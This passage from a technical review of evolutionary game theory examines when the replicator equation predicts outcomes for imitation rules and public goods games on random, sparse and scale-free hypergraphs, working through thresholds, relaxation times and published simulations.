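Suppose strategies 1, 2 and 3 currently earn 2, 5 and 1, and have shares of 10%, 30% and 60%. The population average is 2.3, so strategy 1 is below average and shrinks under the replicator equation. Under the Fermi rule with β = 2, it gains 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.46 from strategy 3 and loses 0.3 × tanh(3) = 0.30 to strategy 2, so it grows. This happens because the size of a payoff difference matters little under strong selection, and strategy 1 earns slightly more than the 60% using strategy 3 but much less than the 30% using strategy 2. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) compares several such processes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It likewise finds that the Fermi process does not reproduce the standard replicator equation in the deterministic limit, but that the copying probability becomes linear under weak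 selection.

### Nonlinear rules with single-game payoffs

Roca and colleagues write that in a well-mixed population the choice of update rule generally does not affect the outcome. The argument above supports this for two strategies and average payoffs. The argument fails when players compare payoffs from single games, because even the rest point can then move.

In one example game, A earns 0 against A and 4 against B, while B always earns 1. If x is the share of A players, they earn 4(1 − x) on average, which equals 1 at x = 3/4. A does better than B below that share and worse above it, so under the replicator equation the share of A settles at 3/4.

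Now let each player's payoff come from one game with a random opponent. A share x of the A players have just earned 0 and the rest have earned 4. The largest payoff gap is 4 − 1 = 3, so Δ = 3. Under proportional imitation, a B player who looks at a successful A player always copies, and an unsuccessful A player who looks at a B player copies with probability 1/3. The flow towards A is 1 − x and the flow towards B is x/3, leaving out the common factor x(1 − x). They balance at x = 3/4, which agrees with the derivation.

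Suppose instead that players copy any better-paid model with certainty. The flow towards B is then x instead of x/3, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

which settles at 1/2. At this point A players earn 2 on average and B players earn 1, but A does not spread. Half of the A players have just earned 0 and are ready to leave, and they leave as readily for a gain of 1 as the B players do for a gain of 3. (The population is better off for it: the average payoff is 1.5 at x = 1/2 and 1 at x = 3/4.)

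*Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) studies this rule under the name "imitate the better realization" and finds that the rest point depends only on the order of the payoffs. For example, suppose that in a coordination game the first strategy earns 10 against itself and 0 against the second, while the second always earns 3. The first strategy takes over from any starting share above 0.3 under the replicator equation, but needs more than 0.5 under the ordinal rule. A population that starts at 0.4 therefore ends up all using the second strategy, even though the first earned more on average at the start (4 against 3). The replicator equation predicts the wrong winner here, which is a worse error than the shift from 3/4 to 1/2.

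The Fermi rule lies between these two extremes. In the game with payoffs 0, 4 and 1, the flows balance when (1 − x) tanh(3β/2) = x tanh(β/2), so the rest point moves from 3/4 towards 1/2 as β grows. The rest point also moves towards 1/2 if a modeller chooses too small a Δ and caps the copying probability at 1. With Δ between 1 and 3, a payoff gap of 3 always leads to copying and a gap of 1 leads to copying with probability 1/Δ, so the rest point is Δ/(Δ + 1).

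| Copying rule | Rest point, average payoffs | Rest point, single-game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, Δ = 3 or more | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Proportional, Δ = 2, capped at 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fermi, β = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Fermi, β = 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Copy any better-paid model | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A Δ that is too large therefore only slows the dynamics, but one that is too small can change the outcome. Fontanari remarks that nonlinear rules such as the Fermi rule do not lead to the replicator equation. This is correct at any fixed β, but the table shows that the effect ranges from a change in speed to a change in outcome, depending on which payoffs players compare.

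Weak selection fixes the prediction for the Fermi rule in both columns. It doesn't for the last rule in the table, which depends only on the order of the payoffs, because shrinking all payoffs by the same factor leaves that order unchanged. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) makes the general point that weak selection is meaningful only if the copying function has a derivative at a payoff difference of zero. The last rule has no derivative there because it jumps from never copying to always copying.

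*Evolution of Behavioral Rules via Context-based Imitation* (2023) still gives a reason to use an ordinal rule. It argues that the rule requires less information because players need to agree only on which of two results is better, and each can measure results on their own scale. If people imitate this way, the replicator equation is the wrong approximation even in an infinite, well-mixed population.

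The two rules still agree in some games. Loginov proves that they differ only in speed when a game has just two possible payoffs, and the same argument covers the majority-vote game, where players earn 0 or 1. The hawk-dove game and the stag hunt from the start of this reference also give identical equations under both rules, although each has four different payoffs, so a modeller who tested an ordinal rule only on these games would miss the difference. With three strategies, the rules can again make different predictions. In rock-paper-scissors with 2 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the strategies' shares spiral towards equality under the replicator equation, but Loginov proves that they cycle forever under the ordinal rule.

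Social dilemmas with a constant payoff gap are safer. In the donation game, a defector's possible payoffs are those of a cooperator plus c, and in the public goods game they are those of a cooperator plus 1 − r. Call this advantage a, and suppose it is positive. When a defector and a cooperator compare payoffs from separate games, the difference is a + Z, where Z is luck and is as likely to be any value z as −z. Let h(z) = p(z) − p(−z), the net chance of a switch towards the player who earns z more. If players are never less likely to copy a model who earns more, h never decreases, and because h(−z) = −h(z), each pair of equally likely outcomes contributes

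h(a + z) + h(a − z) = h(z + a) − h(z − a) ≥ 0

Luck can therefore slow the spread of defectors, but it cannot make cooperators increase on average. In a large well-mixed population, the threshold stays at r = 1 under any such rule, even with single-game payoffs. This is not guaranteed on networks, because neighbours' payoffs are not independent and update rules can interact with local clustering.

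### Copying the best-paid member of a group

Under all the rules so far, the focal player compares itself with one random model. Players in groups can look at everyone at once. In the simulations of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, the program picks a focal player and one of that player's groups, and the focal player applies proportional imitation to the member with the highest payoff. But when they derive the replicator equation, they use the probability of drawing a random pair of a defector and a cooperator from the group. The two procedures are the same only for groups of two.

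How much does this matter? We can work out the answer for a well-mixed population in which everyone with the same strategy has the same average payoff. Let y be the share of the worse strategy. A switch requires a focal player who uses this strategy, which has probability y, and at least one user of the better strategy among the other g − 1 members. The probability that all of them use the worse strategy is y^(g − 1), so the probability of at least one exception is 1 − y^(g − 1). The best-paid member then uses the better strategy, and the focal player copies with probability |Q|. Nobody switches in the other direction. The better strategy therefore gains at the rate

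|Q| y(1 − y^(g − 1))

instead of |Q| y(1 − y). Both rates are zero when Q is zero, so the threshold stays at r = 1, and both have the same direction everywhere else.

Copying the group member with the highest payoff, rather than a random one, speeds up the spread of the better strategy most when that strategy is rare. A focal player then has g − 1 chances to find one of its few users instead of one, so the strategy spreads g − 1 times as fast. When the worse strategy is rare, almost every other member uses the better one, so the two rates are nearly equal. At r = 0.8 in groups of three, defectors who start at 1% need 41 time steps to reach 50% when players copy a random member, but only 22 when they copy the member with the highest payoff.

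From an even start the difference is much smaller, because most of the time goes into eliminating the last users of the worse strategy. The quantity y^(g − 1) follows a logistic curve with rate (g − 1)|Q|, which gives a relaxation time of

T = [ln(N^(g − 1) − 1) − ln(2^(g − 1) − 1)] / ((g − 1)|Q|)

For N = 1,000, g = 3 and r = 0.8, this is 57 time steps instead of 62. In groups of five, it is 106 instead of 117. No group size shortens the time by more than about 10%.

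In a related rule in the review by Roca and colleagues, a player checks all k neighbours, and each has a separate chance of persuading the player to switch. In a well-mixed population where each player checks k others at random, the better strategy gains at the rate y[1 − (1 − |Q|(1 − y))^k]. When k|Q| is small, this is close to k|Q| y(1 − y), which is the replicator equation sped up by a factor of k. Checking more players therefore changes the shape of the curve only when a single check is quite likely to lead to a switch, or when the player gets only one attempt at copying, as in the rule of copying the best-paid member.

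Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues also simulated the version with a random group member. The threshold was the same and relaxation was slower, as expected from the calculation. But relaxation also took longer than T = ln(N − 1)/|Q|, the formula that should be exact for this version in a large well-mixed population. The copying rule cannot explain the extra time. The close match between the formula and their main simulations may therefore be partly due to two errors that partly cancel, a copying rule slightly faster than the one in the derivation and a population that is not quite well mixed.

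## When do populations that play in groups follow the equation?

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the replicator equation on hypergraphs, where each player belongs to several groups and plays a public goods game in each. The equation predicts that cooperation takes over when r is above 1 and dies out when r is below 1, whatever the group size. Their simulations nearly matched this prediction when players belonged to many groups. When there were barely enough groups to connect the population, cooperators survived well below r = 1.

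### One step of the simulation

The simulations use uniform random hypergraphs. All groups have the same order g, and every set of g players is equally likely to form a group. Players' hyperdegrees therefore differ only by chance. A thousand players can form 166 million different groups of three, so checking each one would be slow. Instead, the program numbers all possible groups in a fixed order and draws one random number for each group it needs.

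The program picks a focal player and one of its groups, and all members of this group play the public goods game in every group they belong to. The focal player then compares its average payoff with that of the member with the highest payoff and applies proportional imitation.

A single comparison therefore involves many people. If everyone belongs to seven groups of three, the payoffs of one group's three members come from up to 19 games with 39 players in total.

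The population has N = 1,000 players, half of whom cooperate at the start. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues ran the simulations for g = 2, 3, 4 and 5, with up to 10,000 time steps each.

### Why the predicted threshold is the same for every group size

Under the mean-field approximation, the other g − 1 members of a player's group are a random sample of the population. The probability that exactly i of them cooperate is

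P(i) = C(g − 1, i) × x_C^i × x_D^(g − 1 − i)

where C(g − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i players out of g − 1. A defector in such a group earns ir. A cooperator earns (i + 1)r − 1, because it adds its own token to the pot. The averages are

π_D = Σ P(i) × ir

π_C = Σ P(i) × [(i + 1)r − 1]

For every i, the defector earns 1 − r more than the cooperator. The probabilities add up to (x_C + x_D)^(g − 1), which is 1, so

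π_D − π_C = 1 − r

for any group size and any strategy fractions. Only the linear game has this property. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) derives a mean-field equation for nonlinear versions, in which cooperators and defectors can coexist or the starting share can decide the outcome.

We also need to know how often a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs. If a group has w_C cooperators and w_D defectors, the probability that a random member is a cooperator and a second random member is a defector is w_C w_D/(g(g − 1)). In groups of three this is 1/3 for both mixed compositions, which have probabilities 3x_C x_D² and 3x_C² x_D. The total is

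x_C x_D² + x_C² x_D = x_C x_D

The sum gives the same result for every g, because two random members of a random group are simply two random players. Multiplying by the normalized payoff gap Q gives the same replicator equation as before,

dx_D/dt = Q x_D x_C

with its threshold at r = 1, or R = g.

This derivation treats the two players' payoffs as unrelated, but players who compare payoffs in a group also play in that group. In the shared game both receive the same share of the pot, so the defector is ahead by the whole token, 1, instead of 1 − r. If both belong to k groups and share only this one, and all other strategies are random, the average gap is

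[1 + (k − 1)(1 − r)]/k

which is zero at r = k/(k − 1). With seven groups each, the defector has the advantage up to r = 1.17. This is the group version of the finding by Miękisz and Hauert that playing against one's competitors inhibits cooperation. By itself, it would push the threshold above 1.

The effect almost disappears when every possible group exists, because two players then share only a small fraction of their groups. Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, calculate the threshold for this case. For a population that starts evenly split, it is

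r = (N − 1)/(N − g)

This is 1.002 for groups of three among a thousand players, but 1.8 for groups of five among ten. So even when every possible group plays, the equation is exact only in the limit of an infinite population.

### How many groups connect a population?

In a disconnected population, strategies cannot spread from one part to another, so each part evolves separately and x is only an average over the parts. Suppose each player belongs to just one group of three. In a mixed group, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators whatever r is, so the group ends in full defection. A group in which all three happen to cooperate at the start never changes. If half the players cooperate at the start, an eighth of the groups consist only of cooperators, so cooperation ends at 12.5% for both r = 0.5 and r = 2, whereas the replicator equation predicts 0% for r = 0.5 and 100% for r = 2.

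Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore measure density relative to the number of groups needed for a connected hypergraph. The critical hyperdegree and number of groups are

k_c = ln N

L_c = (N/g) ln N

The logarithm comes from players who belong to no group. If players belong to k groups on average, the probability that a given player belongs to none is about e^(−k), so the expected number of such players is Ne^(−k). This number falls to 1 when k = ln N. *On the strength of connectedness of a random hypergraph* (Poole, 2014) proves that if we add random groups one at a time to a large population, the hypergraph almost always becomes connected at the moment the last isolated player joins a group.

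For N = 1,000, k_c is 6.9. The table shows how few of the possible groups exist at L_c.

| Group size g | Groups at L_c | Possible groups | Share that exists | Other players met by each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,454 | 499,500 | 1 in 145 | 7 |
| 3 | 2,303 | 166 million | 1 in 72,000 | 14 |
| 4 | 1,727 | 41 billion | 1 in 24 million | 21 |
| 5 | 1,382 | 8.3 trillion | 1 in 6 billion | 28 |

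Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe L_c as the number of groups that guarantees a connected hypergraph. Poole's result implies that at exactly L_c the probability of being connected tends to 1/e, or 37%, as N grows. For groups of three and N = 1,000, a probability of 99% requires about 3,800 groups. One isolated player among a thousand hardly affects x, but it never changes strategy. An isolated cooperator would therefore keep x_C above zero at every r, so simulations used to find the lowest r at which cooperators survive have to exclude isolated players.

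A connected population is still far from well mixed. In a well-mixed population, every possible group exists and all players meet every combination of other players, so position does not affect payoffs, which is the strictest form of node indistinguishability. At L_c, a player in groups of three meets the same 14 people throughout the run. If a random half of the population cooperates, the share of cooperators among those 14 typically differs from one half by 13 percentage points, so some players start with many more cooperators around them than others.

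### Cooperation below r = 1

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues found that, at L_c, cooperators survived below r = 1 for every group size they tried. The critical value r_c, the lowest r at which cooperators survive, fell as groups got larger. When they added more groups of the same size, r_c rose towards 1.

Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measure this shift in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*. They mainly study groups that switch between two values of r, but they also consider the ordinary game with the same copying rule, 1,000 players and L_c groups. In groups of three, cooperation failed at r = 0.775 and 0.8, barely survived at 0.825 and was stable at 0.875. In groups of four, it failed at 0.72, barely survived at 0.77 and was stable at 0.82. The thresholds are therefore about 0.81 and 0.75, roughly a fifth and a quarter below the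 prediction, respectively.

Stopping the simulations too early does not explain this shift. At r = 0.825 in groups of three, the predicted relaxation time is 72 time steps. Wei and colleagues ran their simulations for 10,000 steps and averaged over the last 4,000.

### Pockets of cooperators

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the surviving cooperators to what they call cooperator bubbles. A sparse hypergraph can be connected and still have regions that share few groups with the rest. If most players in such a region cooperate, the cooperators mainly benefit each other, and few defectors can exploit them. Adding groups to the hypergraph removes this protection.

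This could happen, for example, in groups of three with r = 0.85, where everyone belongs to seven groups. In a group of three cooperators, each earns 1.55. In a group with one defector, the defector earns 1.7 and each cooperator earns 0.7. A cooperator at the edge of the pocket, with one defector in one of its seven groups, earns (6 × 1.55 + 0.7)/7 = 1.43 on average. If the defector's other six groups contain only defectors, it averages 1.7/7 = 0.24. When this defector compares itself with the cooperators in the shared group, it copies them with probability 0.64, so the pocket grows.

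The result changes if the defector shares more groups with the pocket. If five of its groups each contain two cooperators, it earns 1.21, still less than the cooperators at the edge. With six such groups, it earns 1.46 and those cooperators start to copy it. A single defector in the middle of the pocket earns 1.7 and spreads easily. To survive, pockets therefore need to be cut off from most defectors, which becomes less likely as the number of groups grows.

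Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues offer this account as intuition and do not measure the pockets, but it fits the fact that r_c rises with density. They explain the effect of group size similarly. At L_c, a hypergraph with larger groups contains a smaller share of all possible groups, so it is further from the complete hypergraph, on which the equation is exact.

However, the share of possible groups that exist is a doubtful measure of the equation's accuracy, because it also falls as the population grows. At L_c, 1 in 72,000 possible groups of three exists with a thousand players, and 1 in 36 billion with a million. But each player in the larger population belongs to twice as many groups, which ought to make the equation more accurate.

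There is a more direct reason why larger groups deviate more. Let q_C be the share of cooperators among the other members of a cooperator's groups, and q_D the same share for a defector. Cooperators then earn r[1 + (g − 1)q_C] − 1 on average and defectors earn r(g − 1)q_D. The two are equal at

r = 1/[1 + (g − 1)(q_C − q_D)]

In a well-mixed population q_C = q_D, and the threshold is 1. If cooperators are slightly more likely to be grouped with each other, the threshold falls, and it falls further in larger groups because each cooperator has more co-members to benefit from. A difference q_C − q_D of 0.12, chosen here to match the threshold for groups of three, gives 0.89 for pairs and 0.81, 0.74 and 0.68 for groups of three, four and five. The value for groups of four lies within the range that Wei and colleagues found, so the same amount of clustering could explain the thresholds for both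 group sizes. The calculation is only a rough guide, because equal average payoffs do not guarantee that equally many players switch in each direction.

### Is the approximation good near L_c?

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues write that the approximation is also good for sparse hypergraphs, with a number of groups "of the order of the critical value". This is reasonable for a few times L_c, but overstates its accuracy at L_c itself. In groups of three, the equation predicts full defection everywhere between r = 0.83 and r = 1, but cooperators survive in that range. The equation does correctly predict that cooperation appears as r increases, and that it dies out at r = 0.5 and survives at r = 1.5.

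Results on related processes also suggest that a connected hypergraph can be too sparse for the equation to hold. *Accuracy criterion for mean field approximations of Markov processes on hypergraphs* (Keliger and Horváth, 2022) studies processes in which a player's chance of changing depends on the current states of the other members of its groups, as in models of infection or opinion. If each of N players belongs to k groups and all start with the same probabilities of being in each state, the error of the mean-field approximation is at most a constant times 1/√k + 1/√N. With a thousand players at L_c, the first term is 0.38 and the second is 0.03. Adding players would hardly lower this bound unless each player also belonged to more groups. Five times as many groups would reduce the first term to 0.17.

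The bound is sharper for random networks. In *The effects of initial conditions on the accuracy of mean-field approximations*, Dionigi and Keliger (2025) find an error of order 1/k + 1/√N, where k is the average degree, when the initial states are spread evenly enough. For N = 1,000, the 1/k term is almost five times the 1/√N term at k = 6.9, and the two are about equal at k = 35. By this estimate, adding more links stops being the best way to improve the approximation at roughly 5L_c.

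Neither result applies directly to the public goods game, because a player's payoff depends on people outside the group in which the comparison takes place, and because both bounds cover a fixed period rather than the final outcome. Dionigi and Keliger also assume that the average degree grows at least as fast as some positive power of N, and ln N grows more slowly than any such power. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) derives thresholds for the public goods game on regular hypergraphs, where everyone has the same hyperdegree. For the linear game in groups of two and three, these thresholds approach r = 1 as the hyperdegree grows.

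*Randomizing hypergraphs preserving degree correlation and local clustering* (2021) describes three data sets on human contact that can be used to compare the density of real populations with ln N.

| Data set | People or addresses | Average hyperdegree | ln N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school, face-to-face contact | 242 | 127 | 5.5 | 23 |
| High school, face-to-face contact | 327 | 56 | 5.8 | 10 |
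| Enron, recipients of emails | 143 | 32 | 5.0 | 6 |

All three exceed 5k_c, so having too few groups would not by itself rule out the equation. But real groups are not formed at random. Two children who meet in one group probably meet in many others, and a hundred groups drawn from the same few classmates are a much poorer sample of a school than a hundred random groups.

### How long does it take?

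Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues measured relaxation times at 5L_c, where each player belongs to about 35 groups, and found good agreement with the formula T = ln(N − 1)/|Q|. This test does not cover L_c, where cooperators survive the whole run when r is between r_c and 1, so there is no relaxation time to compare with the formula.

The version in which players copy a random group member, called the bipartite implementation, had the same threshold at L_c, so copying the best-paid member does not explain why cooperators survive below r = 1. The slower relaxation of this version, which the copying rule could not explain, appeared at 5L_c.

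Part of the extra time may come from the end of the run. The formula stops when a single player still uses the losing strategy, and in a simulation this player needs time to switch too. Suppose n players still use the losing strategy in a well-mixed population. Under random copying, the expected wait until the next one switches is about N/(|Q|n(N − n)) time steps. Adding up these waits from n = 500 down to n = 1 gives

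(ln N + 0.58)/|Q|

For groups of three with r = 0.8, this is 67 time steps, whereas the formula gives 62. The same calculation for copying the best-paid member also gives 62. If the measured times run until one strategy has taken over completely, we expect the main simulations to match the formula and the bipartite ones to exceed it, even if the hypergraph has no effect. Clustering could slow both versions further, because it makes mixed pairs less frequent than x_C x_D.

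### Groups of different sizes

Real people belong to groups of several sizes, and a larger group may be more or less productive per member. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues allow for this with a synergy factor that depends on group size:

R(g) = αg^β

This β is an exponent and is unrelated to the Fermi rule. The reduced synergy factor is then αg^(β − 1). With β = 0, all groups multiply their pot by the same number, so a token returns less to its owner in a larger group. With β = 1, α is the same as r in the uniform case. With β above 1, larger groups are better for cooperators.

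Let p_g be the share of a player's groups that have size g. The average payoff gap is the average of the gaps for each size,

π_D − π_C = Σ p_g (1 − αg^(β − 1))

Setting this to zero gives the critical value

α_c = 1/Σ p_g g^(β − 1)

The equation leads to full defection when α is below α_c and to full cooperation when α is above it. If half of each player's groups are pairs and half have five members, α_c is 2.86 for β = 0, 1 for β = 1 and 0.29 for β = 2.

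The shares p_g must refer to a player's own groups rather than to all groups in the population, because a group of five appears in five players' lists and a pair in only two. If half of all groups are pairs and half have five members, then 2/7 of a typical player's groups are pairs and 5/7 are groups of five. For β = 0 this gives α_c = 3.5, the average group size, instead of the 2.86 obtained from shares of all groups. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues define p_g as a share of a player's own groups, but use it as a share of all groups when they describe how they built the hypergraphs. Anyone reproducing their comparison first needs to settle which share to use, since the difference can be larger than the errors under discussion.

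They simulated 35 hypergraphs, one for each way of dividing the groups among sizes 2, 3, 4 and 5 so that each size's share is a multiple of a quarter, with β = 0, 1, 2 and 3. At 2k_c, the final outcomes agreed well with the equation, although it slightly overestimated the threshold at low density, as it did for uniform hypergraphs. *Connectivity of random hypergraphs with a given hyperedge size distribution* (Bergman and Leskelä, 2022) shows that, under mild conditions, the average group size is enough to determine when a mixed hypergraph becomes connected, so its density is still easy to judge.

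For β above 1, hypergraphs with the same α_c can have different relaxation times. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that one could therefore choose the threshold and the speed separately. For example, when β = 2, α = 0.2 and all groups have four members, the equation gives a relaxation time of 90 time steps for a thousand players. If half of each player's groups have three members and half have five, α_c is still 0.25 and the payoff gap is still 0.2, but the relaxation time is 152. This difference comes entirely from Δ, which depends on the largest and smallest groups, so it is the copying rule, rather than the groups themselves, that allows the speed to be chosen separately.

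### A model with Fermi copying

Burgio and colleagues studied the same game with different rules. Their players add up payoffs over all their groups instead of averaging them, and all players revise their strategies at the same time, each comparing payoffs with a random neighbour under the Fermi rule. The synergy factor is the same for all group sizes, and the mean-field threshold is the average group size, which agrees with the formula above for β = 0. Below, r is the synergy factor divided by this threshold, so the predicted threshold is again r = 1.

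In the model, a fraction p of the triangles in an ordinary network of 500 players are turned into groups of three. A triangle is a set of three players who are all linked to each other. Each group replaces the links inside its triangle, so the same people still meet but now play as a trio. Comparing p = 0 with p = 1 shows the effect of playing in groups while everyone keeps the same neighbours.

The table gives the lowest r at which cooperators survived. The first two kinds of network have hubs and many triangles, and the third links players at random.

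| Network | Fermi β | Pairs only (p = 0) | All triangles become groups (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holme–Kim | 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Holme–Kim | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Dorogovtsev–Mendes | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Dorogovtsev–Mendes | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Random (Erdős–Rényi) | 1 | just below 1 | just below 1 |

On the first two networks, cooperation survives far below the predicted threshold, and playing in trios lowers the threshold further. Burgio and colleagues attribute this mainly to cooperating hubs. Suppose a hub's neighbours belong to ξ times as many groups as the hub does, where ξ is below 1. The cooperating hub earns as much as a defecting neighbour at

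r = 1/[1 + (g − 1)(q_hub − ξq_D)]

where q_hub is the share of cooperators among the hub's co-members. This is the earlier formula with an extra factor for unequal hyperdegrees. If half of everyone's co-members cooperate and the neighbours have a third as many groups as the hub, the formula gives 0.75 for pairs and 0.60 for trios, close to the simulations. The advantage comes from adding up payoffs over many groups, so it need not carry over to models that average them.

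The result for random networks supports the equation for random pairs but provides little evidence about random groups. A random network with 500 players and six links each has only about 36 triangles among 1,500 links, so even at p = 1, nearly all games are still played in pairs. The result is therefore consistent with the findings of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, who found a clear shift for groups of three at a similar density and the smallest deviation for pairs.

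Burgio and colleagues also found that some runs ended with both cooperators and defectors. Near the threshold with β = 1, this happened in up to 12% of runs on Holme–Kim networks and 40% on Dorogovtsev–Mendes networks. The runs that did reach full cooperation or full defection took far less than the time allowed, so the others were not just slow. They were caught in what the paper calls topological traps. In the simplest kind, a player who connects a cooperating region to a defecting one keeps switching strategies, and neither strategy spreads past that player. At β = 0.1, where payoffs matter less and chance can break such a cycle, at most 2.4% of runs ended with both strategies.

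To find out which network feature matters, they rewired the links in two ways. The traps remained when the rewiring preserved each player's degree and the share of its neighbours who are linked to each other. Rewiring that preserved the degrees of connected players but removed most triangles eliminated the traps, while the threshold for pairs rose only slightly, to about 0.8. In this model, hubs are mostly responsible for the lower threshold and triangles for the lasting coexistence. The replicator equation for the linear game allows neither, because its threshold is always r = 1 and it has mixed rest points only at that value.

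## Does the equation survive when some players have many more connections?

The replicator equation doesn't account for how many groups a player belongs to (the player's hyperdegree), yet the hubs in Burgio and colleagues' networks moved the threshold for cooperation far below r = 1. The equation can still hold when hyperdegrees are unequal, provided that players compare average payoffs and well-connected players meet the same mix of people as everyone else. It usually fails if players compare total payoffs, because a player can then earn more by playing more often.

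### The derivation with unequal hyperdegrees

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues repeat their derivation with separate fractions of cooperators and defectors for each hyperdegree, the number of groups a player belongs to. A fraction p(k) of players have hyperdegree k, and x_Ck and x_Dk are the fractions of cooperators and defectors among them. The overall fraction of cooperators is then x_C = Σ p(k) x_Ck.

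Take a player with hyperdegree k and one of its groups. The hyperdegrees of the other g − 1 members form a list k'', which occurs with probability p(k''|k). Let n(k'') be the average number of cooperators among members with these hyperdegrees. A defector with hyperdegree k and a cooperator with hyperdegree k' then earn, on average per game,

π_Dk = Σ p(k''|k) × r n(k'')

π_Ck' = Σ p(k''|k') × [r(n(k'') + 1) − 1]

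where the sums run over all possible lists. For any single list the two payoffs differ by 1 − r, but the sums weight the lists differently, so the gap can depend on k and k'. Now suppose that p(k''|k) = p(k''), which means that a player's hyperdegree carries no information about the hyperdegrees of its co-members. The weights are then the same in both sums and add up to 1, which leaves

π_Dk − π_Ck' = 1 − r

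for all k and k'. This is the condition of node indistinguishability. Players may belong to different numbers of groups, provided that their neighbourhoods are statistically equivalent. Someone in fifty groups and someone in five then play in the same kinds of group, and averaging removes the difference in how often they play.

Because payoffs are averages, Δ and the normalized payoff gap Q are the same as before. When r is below 1, only cooperators switch, and a cooperator who looks at a random co-member sees a defector with probability x_D. The share of defectors among players with hyperdegree k therefore grows at the rate Q x_Ck x_D. Multiplying by p(k) and summing over k gives

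dx_D/dt = Q x_D x_C

which is the plain replicator equation. When r is above 1, defectors switch instead and the result is the same.

In the condition p(k''|k) = p(k''), the right-hand side must describe members of groups, not players drawn from the whole population. Suppose half of all players belong to two groups each and the other half to ten. The second half fills 10/12, or 83%, of all places in groups, so even in a random hypergraph 83% of a player's co-members belong to ten groups. The main text of the paper assumes only that p(k''|k) does not depend on k, which is enough to derive the payoff gap. The last step of the derivation also requires that players in many groups and players in few defect equally often, since otherwise the share of defectors among co-members would not equal x_D. Assigning strategies at random ensures this at the start, and it remains true because the fraction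 of defectors then changes at the same rate for every hyperdegree.

If the first cooperators are hubs, the payoff gap is still 1 − r, so only the speed changes, not the outcome. Suppose 5% of players cooperate at first, in groups of three with r = 1.2, and focal players look at a random co-member. If the cooperators are a random sample, they reach 50% after 38 time steps. If they are hubs who fill 20% of all places, they reach it after 22, because others see them more often. If they are poorly connected players who fill 1% of places, they reach it after 59.

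The condition fails when the hyperdegrees of co-members are correlated. In the example with two and ten groups, suppose the busy players mostly meet each other and make up 90% of each other's co-members. They then make up only 50% of the others' co-members. If 60% of the busy players and 40% of the others cooperate, 58% of a busy player's co-members are cooperators, compared with 50% for the others. The payoff gap between defectors and cooperators then depends on which players are compared. In groups of three with r = 0.8, a defector in two groups earns 0.07 more than a cooperator in ten, while a defector in ten groups earns 0.33 more than a cooperator in two.

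But if both kinds of player cooperate equally often, everyone has the same share of cooperators around them, and the gap is again 0.2 regardless of the correlation. A random start therefore gives the plain equation even on a correlated hypergraph, as long as only these expected payoffs matter. Node indistinguishability is sufficient but not necessary for the equation to hold, so a correlation alone does not explain a departure from the equation.

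### Power and scale-free hypergraphs

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the condition on two families of hypergraphs with unequal hyperdegrees. They kept the 1,000 players, the group sizes and the L_c groups of the uniform case. In each family, a parameter μ between 0 and 1 controls how unequal the hyperdegrees are.

In a "power" random hypergraph, the players are numbered, and groups with low-numbered members are more likely to be included. In scale-free hypergraphs, the share of players with hyperdegree k falls as k^(−λ), with λ = 1 + 1/μ, so a few players belong to a large share of all groups. A lower λ means more inequality, and λ falls from 3 at μ = 0.5 to 2 at μ = 1.

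For every μ, the threshold on power hypergraphs was the same as in the uniform case. On scale-free hypergraphs, it rose towards r = 1 as μ grew, so the hubs reduced cooperation.

The power hypergraphs may be a weaker test than they seem. Player 1 is the lowest-numbered member of any group it joins, so the published recipe raises its probability of belonging to a group from g/N to (1 + μ)g/N. The best-connected player is therefore expected to belong to at most twice the average number of groups, or about 14 instead of 7. This seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that the largest hyperdegree is 1.5 orders of magnitude above the uniform case. If the simulations followed the recipe, they tested the equation's threshold only where players differed little in how many groups they belonged to.

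In discussing the scale-free case, Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues return to the pockets of cooperators that survive below r = 1 in sparse hypergraphs. A hub belongs to so many groups that it connects regions that would otherwise be nearly separate, which lets defectors reach these pockets. They also mention correlations, which arise because the number of groups is fixed, so when hubs take more places in them, fewer are left for other players.

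If the paper uses the usual version of the scale-free algorithm, in which player i fills a place with probability proportional to i^(−μ), this crowding out would leave roughly a sixth of the players in no group of three at μ = 1. The paper, however, describes the players outside the main component as a minimal fraction. It leaves them out of the results, and the remaining players would belong to about 8.3 groups on average instead of 6.9. Part of the shift towards r = 1 may therefore come from this higher average.

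Surprisingly, the scale-free hypergraphs, which violate node indistinguishability, come closer to the predicted threshold than the uniform ones, which satisfy it. The condition concerns only hyperdegrees, so a uniform hypergraph at L_c can satisfy it and still contain pockets of cooperators, which lower the threshold. Hubs break up these pockets and so remove this source of error. A threshold near 1 does not mean that the equation also predicts the speed correctly, or that hubs and other players switch at the same rate.

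### Why adding up payoffs favours cooperating hubs

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues note that their result contradicts earlier simulations on ordinary networks. The best known are in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (Santos and Pacheco, 2005), which used the Barabási–Albert model. In this model, new players join a network one at a time and prefer to link to players who already have many links. The early players become hubs, and the exponent λ is 3.

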